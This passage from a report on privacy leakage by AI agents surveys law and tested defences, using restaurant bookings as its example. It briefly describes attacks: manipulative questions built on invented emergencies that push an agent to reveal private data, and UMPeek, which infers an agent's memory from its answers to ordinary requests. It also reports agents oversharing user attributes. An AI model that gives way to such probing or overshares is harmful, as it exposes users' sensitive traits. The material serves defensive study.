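The proposal would still make it easier to train AI on personal data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that ends up in training sets. If Dana's chats became training data, the exception could cover her halal requests. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training.

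Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The Court's broad reading is therefore still the law in December 2026.

### California's purpose test

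The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see the inferences it has made about them, even those drawn from public information. The right to delete covers only information that the business collected from the consumer, so a business could argue that it may keep inferences it made itself.

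Californians can also limit how a business uses sensitive information, which includes data revealing religion, ethnicity or health. This right doesn't apply if the business collects or processes the data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. The European Court rejected that distinction in the pharmacy case, and it leads to different results for the same booking:

| What the booking service does | EU | California |
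|---|---|---|
| Passes "halal" or "kosher" to the kitchen and does nothing else with it | Probably sensitive, so it needs explicit consent or another exception | Ordinary personal information |
| Labels the diner "likely Muslim" or "likely Jewish" | Sensitive, even if the label is wrong | Probably sensitive; the diner can see the label and limit its use |
| Keeps a list of Persian dinners without drawing a conclusion | Unclear | Ordinary personal information |

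California also treats location as sensitive if it is precise enough to place a person within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet, or about 1.0 square km. Dana's first "near home" request narrowed her home's location to an area about twice that size, which is too large to count, but the overlap after her second request was small enough. However, the definition covers only data derived from a device, so an estimate from two restaurant bookings may fall outside it.

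The Californian law applies mainly to large businesses and those that handle many people's data, which would cover a national booking service but not most restaurants. It requires these businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a signal that browsers send to tell every site not to sell or share the user's data. Ukani and colleagues found that none of the eight browser agents sent it. A Californian who has turned on the signal in Firefox could lose that protection by asking one of these agents to make the booking.

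### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law gives people too little control over what companies conclude about them. People can correct a wrong address but have difficulty contesting a prediction or an opinion. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences in advance. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences that failed these tests.

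Dana's agent could easily justify using "eats halal" to choose her next restaurant. A booking service that sold a list of "likely Muslim" diners would probably fail on the first two points, because Dana gave the note to a kitchen so it could cook her dinner. It might also fail on reliability, since many people on the list might not be Muslim.

The European judgments establish when data are sensitive, but not whether an inference drawn from them is reasonable. One objection to the judgments is that they make almost all data sensitive, since owning a flashlight can be a clue to race and a surname can be a clue to ethnicity. If every clue needs explicit consent, people will face so many requests that they stop reading them, or companies will ignore the rule. The legal scholar Daniel Solove made a version of this argument in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) and concluded that the law should regulate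 harm and risk instead of listing sensitive categories. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Barczentewicz more generally blames regulators' "maximalist readings" of EU data law for making reform necessary.

The objection is strong for flashlights but weaker for halal notes, whose link to religion is obvious to any reader. A probability threshold could separate the two, but someone would have to set it, and the right threshold for an ad is unlikely to be right for an insurance decision. California's purpose test avoids this problem and doesn't restrict the kitchen's use of the notes. But a service's purpose can change. It can store dietary notes as ordinary information for ten years, then start profiling diners after the notes have already reached its marketing partners.

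Wachter and Mittelstadt's test puts the burden of justifying a conclusion on the company that draws it, which seems the better place for it. But to show that "likely Muslim" is reliable, a company needs to know which of its diners are Muslim, and would have to collect the data that Article 9 protects. EU lawmakers have faced the same difficulty with discrimination by AI systems. In 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for a separate set of amendments that let developers process sensitive data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert.

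## Mitigations that have been tested, and those that have not

The law can limit how a company uses an inference, but the evidence for that inference remains. Developers and users can try to reduce that evidence by changing the agent's instructions, the data it receives, the records it keeps, the messages and tool calls it sends, and the links between one task and the next. Each change helps against only some observers. For example, if Dana's agent writes more discreet notes to restaurants, the agent's provider can still read everything she typed.

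### Instructing the agent to be discreet

The cheapest defence is an extra sentence or two in the agent's instructions. Huang and colleagues repeated their test of routine messages after telling the agents not to "overshare sensitive personal information" and to include only the details that the recipient needed to act on the request. The table shows each result without and then with this instruction:

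| Model | A reply names the attribute | One of three guesses is correct | Reply meets all the needs the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
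| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

The instruction helped with every model and had little downside, but it worked much better against direct disclosure than against inference. GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive attribute, yet the recipient could still infer it in 25.2% of cases. The wording may be part of the reason, since it doesn't tell the agent to consider what the recipient might infer. Once an agent has decided to ask for a low-salt meal, the caterer needs to know about the salt, so the agent can follow the instruction and still reveal the user's hypertension.

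With the instruction in place, extra reasoning made little difference. The guesser's first guess was correct in 24.8% of cases at low reasoning effort, 21.0% at medium and 23.9% at high. Deleting the attribute's name from the memory also had almost no effect (20.6%, compared with 21.0%). The rate fell to 14.0% when the memory contained only a statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes". Detailed records may leak more because they mention insulin, devices and diets that the agent can turn into requests. A short label could therefore be safer when the agent writes to a hotel, although it is worse if someone steals the memory.

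A similar instruction backfired on Amazon. Roh and colleagues told a GPT-4o agent to be careful not to use irrelevant information from the user's message, and in a test with 13 invented users, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suggest that the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details and led to longer browsing sessions, with more chances to reveal them. This was a small test of an old model, so it doesn't establish that such warnings usually backfire. But in tests by Shahriar and colleagues, browsing agents told not to reveal personal details still usually clicked the option matching their secret.

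Qiao and colleagues tested three instructions on agents that reach sensitive conclusions by combining tool results: include only what the task requires, consider the recipient and purpose, or follow privacy laws and policies. With the models' reasoning switched off, leakage fell from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. With reasoning on, it fell from 81.4% to 69.8% at best, while task completion dropped from 97.9% to 94.2%. Reasoning also exposes sensitive conclusions to anyone who can read the logs. Without any of the three instructions, the sensitive conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the models' written reasoning, and in 11.0% of cases it appeared there but not in the final answer.

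Training reduced leakage somewhat more than instructions did. Qiao and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-32B, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. On 500 new cases, leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, compared with 74.0% for the best instruction. Completion fell from 98.8% to 97.4%. They built the new cases by the same method as the training cases, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

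### Why an instruction worked against the memory loop

One instruction did achieve its aim. In the memory loop, an assistant's remarks lead users to confirm things about themselves, which then go into the record. Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about the value of any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised it. The assistant could still draw on what the user had asked for, tried or preferred before. They compared this with other defences, using two open models and the same 300 simulated users:

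| Version of the assistant | Leakage | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, with users' messages anonymised | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, with stored summaries anonymised | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, blocking messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
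| Memory, blocking messages that state or hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |

With the instruction, the share of replies that mentioned an attribute fell from 54% to 12%, and leakage returned to about the level without memory. The assistant remained as helpful but lost a little coherence, which measures how well a reply fits with and builds on what the user said in earlier sessions. The effect on leakage was similar when a different model played the users and when the assistant stored its memory in two other ways, although helpfulness fell slightly in most of these tests.

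This instruction targets a different leak from the one Huang and colleagues studied. It rules out a type of remark that is easy to recognise and rarely needed for the task. For example, an assistant can suggest a date for Dana's work event without adding "once your fast is over". An agent that writes to a hotel has a harder job, because it must make requests on the user's behalf and work out what a stranger could infer from each one.

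The standard of success was also lower. The instruction removed the 5 points of leakage that memory had added, but the other 53% came from records that would have been revealing anyway, and someone who obtained them could still infer many of the attributes. The instruction also doesn't cover messages to outsiders. Dana's agent could follow it when talking to her and still ask a hotel for a quiet place to pray.

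### Giving the agent only what the task needs

Data minimisation relies on the fact that an agent can't reveal information it never received. Bagdasarian and colleagues applied it in AirGapAgent in 2024, using two language models. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and stored data and selects the items the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and can access only those items. The minimiser receives nothing the outside party writes, so a trick question can't make it release more. If the outside party requests more data, the agent can ask the user.

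Suppose Dana's stored data include her name, phone number, home address, diet, religion, medication and her mother's travel dates. She asks for a table for four at a particular Persian restaurant on Thursday at 7:30. The minimiser passes only her name, phone number and dietary rule to the second model. If the restaurant asks about the occasion, the second model cannot answer. If the restaurant asks for a home address to post a voucher, the agent checks with Dana, who can refuse.

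Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent with 20 invented people, 26 items of information about each, and eight tasks, including booking a table. Some questions came with a made-up emergency, such as an alien invasion that the agent could stop only by revealing the user's age. In the easier version of the test, an ordinary agent running Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of private items when the questions were plain and 45.2% when they were manipulative. AirGapAgent withheld 97.2% and 96.7%, respectively. But when the questions were plain, it correctly answered 88.7% of the appropriate ones, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent. Gemini Ultra had also labelled what was appropriate, which probably helped its score. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent withheld 86.8% of private items from manipulative questions.

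The minimiser needs a clear description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as "recommend", the average share of private items withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For table bookings, the share fell only from 99.8% to 96.6%. Even properly minimised data may suggest the user's gender and ethnicity, for example through an email address that contains their first name and surname.

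These tests measured direct disclosure, meaning whether the agent gave a private item when asked for it. Huang and colleagues expect that minimisation would also prevent many indirect cues. They cite AirGapAgent and the later "firewalls" by Abdelnabi and colleagues, both of which restrict an agent to data relevant to its task, but they tested neither. Their control condition is the ideal case, because an agent that never receives the diabetes records can't reveal what they contain. A real minimiser would have to find those records in the rest of the memory, including records that never use the word "diabetes". Removing them would also prevent the agent from arranging a low-sugar breakfast unprompted, as it might otherwise have done.

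Minimisation may make agents better at some tasks. When Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant details from their shopping requests, one agent program's success rate rose from 73.4% to 99.4%. They also describe the largest improvement as 17.9%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures, but an improvement is plausible because the agent had fewer distractions. They had already labelled which details were irrelevant, and a minimiser in real use would not have those labels.

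### Why minimal bookings still form a pattern

AirGapAgent's minimiser processes one task at a time. Each of Dana's ten bookings could pass through it with only a name, phone number, restaurant, time and party size, plus the word "halal" where the kitchen needs it. The booking service would still have a record of six Persian dinners, four halal notes and a table for nine on the Persian new year.

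In the earlier example with invented numbers, minimisation can't lower the likelihood ratio of a booking for cuisine C, because the agent has to name the restaurant. The probability that the user belongs to group G therefore stays at 98% if the bookings are independent, or 14% if they overlap heavily.

Minimisation does remove other kinds of clue, such as the mother's visit or Dana's home coordinates. This is useful because different kinds of clue often overlap less in what they reveal than repeated visits to similar restaurants do. An agent could also keep a list of what each service has received and warn Dana when the next booking would add something revealing. She could then phone the restaurant or use another service. AirGapAgent keeps no such list, and its minimiser uses only the current task, the stored data and the user's general privacy preferences.

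### Rewriting messages, memories and logs

Anonymisation tries to remove the clues from a text while keeping the rest. Kaneko and colleagues used a method by Staab and colleagues in which a language model lists the attributes that a text reveals, identifies the words responsible, rewrites them, and then repeats these steps on the new version. They applied it either to each user message before the assistant saw it or to each summary before the assistant stored it.

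Both anonymised versions reduced leakage to 49% and 51%, below the level without memory. But they also made memory much less useful. Coherence fell from 4.5 to 3.3 with anonymised messages and to 3.5 with anonymised summaries, close to the 3.2 of an assistant with no memory. For example, if Dana's stored summary changes from "wanted a halal Persian restaurant near home" to "wanted a restaurant that met a dietary requirement", the assistant can't use it to choose her next dinner.

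The two versions also protect against different observers. Anonymised summaries protect only against someone who obtains the memory, because the assistant has already read the original messages. Anonymised messages could also keep clues from the provider, if Dana's own device did the rewriting.

Blocking revealing messages had similar drawbacks. The stricter filter reduced leakage to 47%, the lowest of any version, but the assistant scored slightly lower on helpfulness than one without memory. No real service could run this filter, because it needs the user's true attributes to judge whether a message hints at them.

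Newer anonymisers look more closely at how an observer reasons. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes one, TRACE, that identifies the revealing words and the chain of reasoning that leads from them to an attribute. After the full system rewrote the texts, GPT-3.5-Turbo identified 26.86% of attributes on its first guess and 56.38% within three guesses. When the researchers left out these two steps, it identified 37.14% on its first guess. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably recover more.

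Companies and researchers often remove names, places and other identifiers before they share logs. This prevents a reader from looking up a user's name, but much of the evidence about the user's attributes remains in the logs. After Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which ChatGPT users identified themselves, a model could still infer most users' countries from what they discussed and how they wrote.

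A booking log has the same weakness. Suppose a service replaces Dana's name and phone number with a customer number and deletes her notes. The restaurants, dates and party sizes remain, and the customer number links all ten dinners, so someone who joined her for two of them might still find her record.

### Checking replies before they go out

A separate program can check each reply before the agent sends it. Li and colleagues tested three such defences against UMPeek, their method for inferring what an agent has in memory from how it answers a series of ordinary requests. Two of them were PrivacyChecker, which checks whether the information in a reply suits the setting, and the Theory-of-Mind defence, which assesses how the person asking could use the reply. After 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek's score was still about 65% of its undefended level with PrivacyChecker and 90% with the Theory-of-Mind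 defence.

Both defences looked more effective after a single reply than after many. A program that checks each reply separately would probably allow a single vegetarian suggestion, even if several together would reveal the user's diet.

The third defence, Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control, compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without the user's data. It adds up the differences over several requests and withholds a choice once the total passes a threshold. UMPeek's average score was 0.19 with this defence, 0.32 with PrivacyChecker and 0.44 with the Theory-of-Mind defence. Based on these scores and the percentages above, UMPeek's average score with no defence was about 0.49.

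The protection made the agents' answers less useful. On all four sets of test users, agents did worse at personalised tasks with the third defence than with the Theory-of-Mind defence. Li and colleagues found no threshold that both prevented recovery and preserved the performance of an undefended agent. For example, if Dana's agent would recommend a steakhouse without her data and a halal restaurant with it, the difference reveals something about her, but it is also why she wants a personalised agent.

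Keeping a running total added little. When the researchers removed it but kept the comparison, UMPeek's score rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 in a smaller test. This weakens the case for an agent that tracks what each service has received, although up to 17 requests from one outsider are quite different from months of bookings.

Huang and colleagues propose two other checks but didn't test either. A second model could rewrite a reply to remove unnecessary cues, or the agent could explain the risk and ask the user before sending the message. If asked, Dana might approve a request for a hotel refrigerator but remove the words "for insulin". Approval takes time and attention, and people who are asked often may start to approve messages automatically.

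### Making tool calls less specific

A tool call can reveal more than its purpose requires. In an example from *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026), someone asks a home assistant about the weather at their doctor's office, and the assistant sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service that needs only the town. Shabista, Gupta and Raunak built a sanitiser that makes outgoing requests more general and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The description of their talk gives a target of "significant reduction in data leakage" but no measured results.

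This approach works well for searches. Dana's agent could ask for restaurants in her district, receive a longer list, and calculate the distances on her own device. If the search covered a 2 km by 2 km area with 10,000 people per square km, the service would know only that she was probably one of 40,000 people. The booking can't be vague in the same way, because the restaurant needs an exact time and party size.

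Duan and colleagues found that the arguments of tool calls contain much of the useful evidence, which supports sanitising them. But the results that services return also help an observer, raising accuracy by 10.01 percentage points over tool descriptions and call order alone, compared with 13.18 points for arguments. A sanitiser therefore has to make the results less specific too. Searching by district would do this, but hiding the coordinates from a gateway would not if the search still returned the ten nearest restaurants.

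*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) calculates how often an agent gives each tool information that the tool should not receive, and notes that the risk is often concentrated in a few places, such as ticketing tools, notifications and shared notes. Developers could start with those tools by changing their input formats, limiting free-text fields or restricting when an agent may call them. For restaurant bookings, they could replace the free-text special request with a list of common dietary options, which would let Dana's agent select "halal" but leave it no space to mention her mother.

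### Breaking the links between tasks

An observer learns more from linked tasks than from separate ones. In PrivacyTrace, a gateway beat guessing by 14.8 points, and about 6.5 of those points came from linking four of a person's tasks. Duan and colleagues compared observers and did not test a defence, so about 6.5 points is the most that unlinking the tasks could have removed.

Starting a new session doesn't unlink Dana's bookings, because each one has her name and phone number. She would need a different name, number and email address each time, and perhaps a different payment card. A service that could see only one C booking from each alias would estimate a 17% chance that the person belonged to G, and could never reach 98%. It might still link the aliases if every booking was for a halal meal for four on a weeknight within the same few streets. Dana would also lose her loyalty points,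 and a restaurant that wants a deposit or needs to phone her might refuse the booking. None of the studies of agents' leakage discussed so far measured these drawbacks.

Fresh sessions help more with agents that carry information from one website to the next. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, agents chose the neutral option far more often when they had skipped the first website. An agent that forgot the first site before visiting the second would probably behave similarly, but it couldn't do tasks that need information from both sites, such as booking a table around a calendar appointment.

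Running the agent and its model on the user's device prevents the AI provider from observing the agent's activity but, as Shabista and colleagues emphasise, the agent still sends tool calls to outside services. Local execution may also let the user's internet provider see which domains the agent visits, which would be mostly hidden if the agent ran on an AI provider's servers.

### Hiding the network traffic

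Jeong and colleagues tested defences against an internet provider or other network operator that watches a research agent's traffic. In one defence, the agent researches decoy questions alongside the real one. The decoys stay close to the original subject but have a different purpose. For example, a question about recognising depression in a friend might run alongside one that compares yoga and meditation for better sleep.

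When the observer tried to reconstruct the user's question from the domains, the score for matching the question's goal fell from 0.77 without decoys to 0.61 with one decoy and 0.57 with five. Mixing the real and decoy domains more thoroughly didn't help, and the score was 0.65 with five decoys and full mixing.

The researchers tried to hide the user's traits with decoys from an invented persona who differed from the user in, for example, religion or politics. The observer's median score fell by 24.3% for occupational traits and 8.1% for demographic traits, but did not fall for behavioural ones. It is not entirely clear which group of traits the decoys protected most, because the study elsewhere gives the highest median score to demographic traits rather than occupational ones.

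Each decoy adds another full round of research, and Jeong and colleagues measured only part of the extra time and expense. Decoys are even less practical for restaurants. Dana's agent could run fake searches, but a booking service can see which search led to a real booking. Making fake bookings as well would take tables from other diners.

The other defence was to visit fewer distinctive sites. An agent can often answer from its own knowledge or from large general sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. When the researchers reduced the visible domains to a tenth, the quality rating of the agent's reports barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.54, and the same-goal score fell to 0.61. At 2% of the domains, the same-goal score fell to 0.35 and the quality rating to 7.65. This defence does little harm to research, but an agent making a booking has to contact the booking service. Dana could book through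 a site that lists every kind of restaurant instead of visiting the Persian restaurant's own site. That would hide the cuisine from her internet provider but give the booking site another record of it.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that only VPNs and similar anonymity systems offer robust protection against this observer, though they did not test any. A VPN hides the domains from Dana's internet provider but lets the VPN company see them. The internet provider can still see much of the timing and volume of the encrypted traffic.

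### What differential privacy could promise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. In the local version, the user's device adds randomness to a value before sending it. The method satisfies the definition with a privacy setting ε if, for any two true values x and x′ and any output y:

Pr(y | x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(y | x′)

This means no output can have a likelihood ratio above e^ε. If ε is small, the observer's odds can't change much, whatever else they know and however good their model is. Most of the other defences have been shown to work only against the observers in a particular test.

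An exact booking can't meet this condition. Dana's agent books restaurant A with probability 1 if she wants A, and with probability 0 if she wants restaurant B. The likelihood ratio is infinite, so no value of ε is large enough. To meet the condition, the agent would have to book the wrong restaurant some of the time.

Suppose there are 20 restaurants, and the agent chooses the right one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 19) and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. With ε = 1, Dana gets the right restaurant 12.5% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require e^ε = 171, so a single booking could multiply an observer's odds by 171. The limits multiply over repeated bookings, so with ε = 1, one booking can multiply the odds by at most about 2.7, and ten bookings by at most about 22,000.

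Bagdasarian and colleagues reject local differential privacy for agents because it always adds noise, even when the recipient should have the exact information. Adding noise makes more sense for a search. Dana's agent could send a randomly shifted location and then sort the results by their true distance from her home. It should reuse the same shifted location for every search. If it chose a new one for each of ten searches, with a typical error of 1 km in each direction, an observer could average them and reduce the error to about 300 m.

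A booking service can also use differential privacy when it publishes statistics. It could add noise to the number of Persian dinners booked in each district, so that the published figures would be almost the same with or without Dana's bookings. This protects her from people who read the statistics, but the service still has her exact history. Readers can also still learn a general pattern from the statistics and apply it to her. For browsing agents, Jeong and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work.

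### The defences compared

The percentages below come from different tests, so they show the size of each defence's effect in its own test but can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Observer it works against | Measured effect | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to overshare | People who receive the agent's messages | Correct guesses fell from 40.8% to 25.2% for GPT-6.1-Sol; oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small shopping test | Up to 2.3 points fewer replies that met the user's needs | Simulated tasks: Huang and colleagues; Roh and colleagues |
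| Instruction not to mention attributes to the user | Anyone who obtains the memory | Leakage fell from 58% to 53%, about the level without memory | Slightly less coherence | Simulated users: Kaneko and colleagues |
| Retraining the model | People who read the agent's answers | Leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8% | 1.4 points less task completion | One model: Qiao and colleagues |
| Data minimisation | Outside parties, including manipulative ones | Private items withheld from manipulative questions rose from 45.2% to 96.7% | About 10 points fewer correct answers to appropriate questions | Direct disclosure only: Bagdasarian and colleagues |
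| Anonymising messages or memory | Anyone who obtains the memory | Leakage fell from 58% to 49% or 51% | Most of the coherence that memory adds | Simulated users: Kaneko and colleagues |
| Checking replies | Outsiders who send repeated requests | UMPeek's score fell from about 0.49 to between 0.19 and 0.44 | Worse personalised answers with the strongest defence | Simulated users: Li and colleagues |
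| Less specific tool calls | Outside services and gateways | Not reported | Not reported | Prototype: Shabista and colleagues |
| Unlinking tasks | Gateways | Accuracy would fall from 32.77% to 26.25% at best; guessing scores 17.97% | Not measured | Comparison of observers: Duan and colleagues |
| Running the agent on the user's device | The agent's provider | Not measured | Network operators may see more | Follows from where the data go |
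| Decoy questions | Network operators | Same-goal score fell from 0.77 to 0.57 with five decoys | Five extra rounds of research | Simulated research: Jeong and colleagues |
| Visiting fewer domains | Network operators | Same-goal score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 with a tenth of the domains | Almost no loss of report quality | Simulated research: Jeong and colleagues |
| VPN | Internet providers | Not measured | The VPN company sees the domains | Recommended by Jeong and colleagues |
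| Differential privacy | Services that receive noisy searches; readers of published statistics | Not measured for agents | Less accurate searches and statistics; impossible for an exact booking | Mathematical guarantee |
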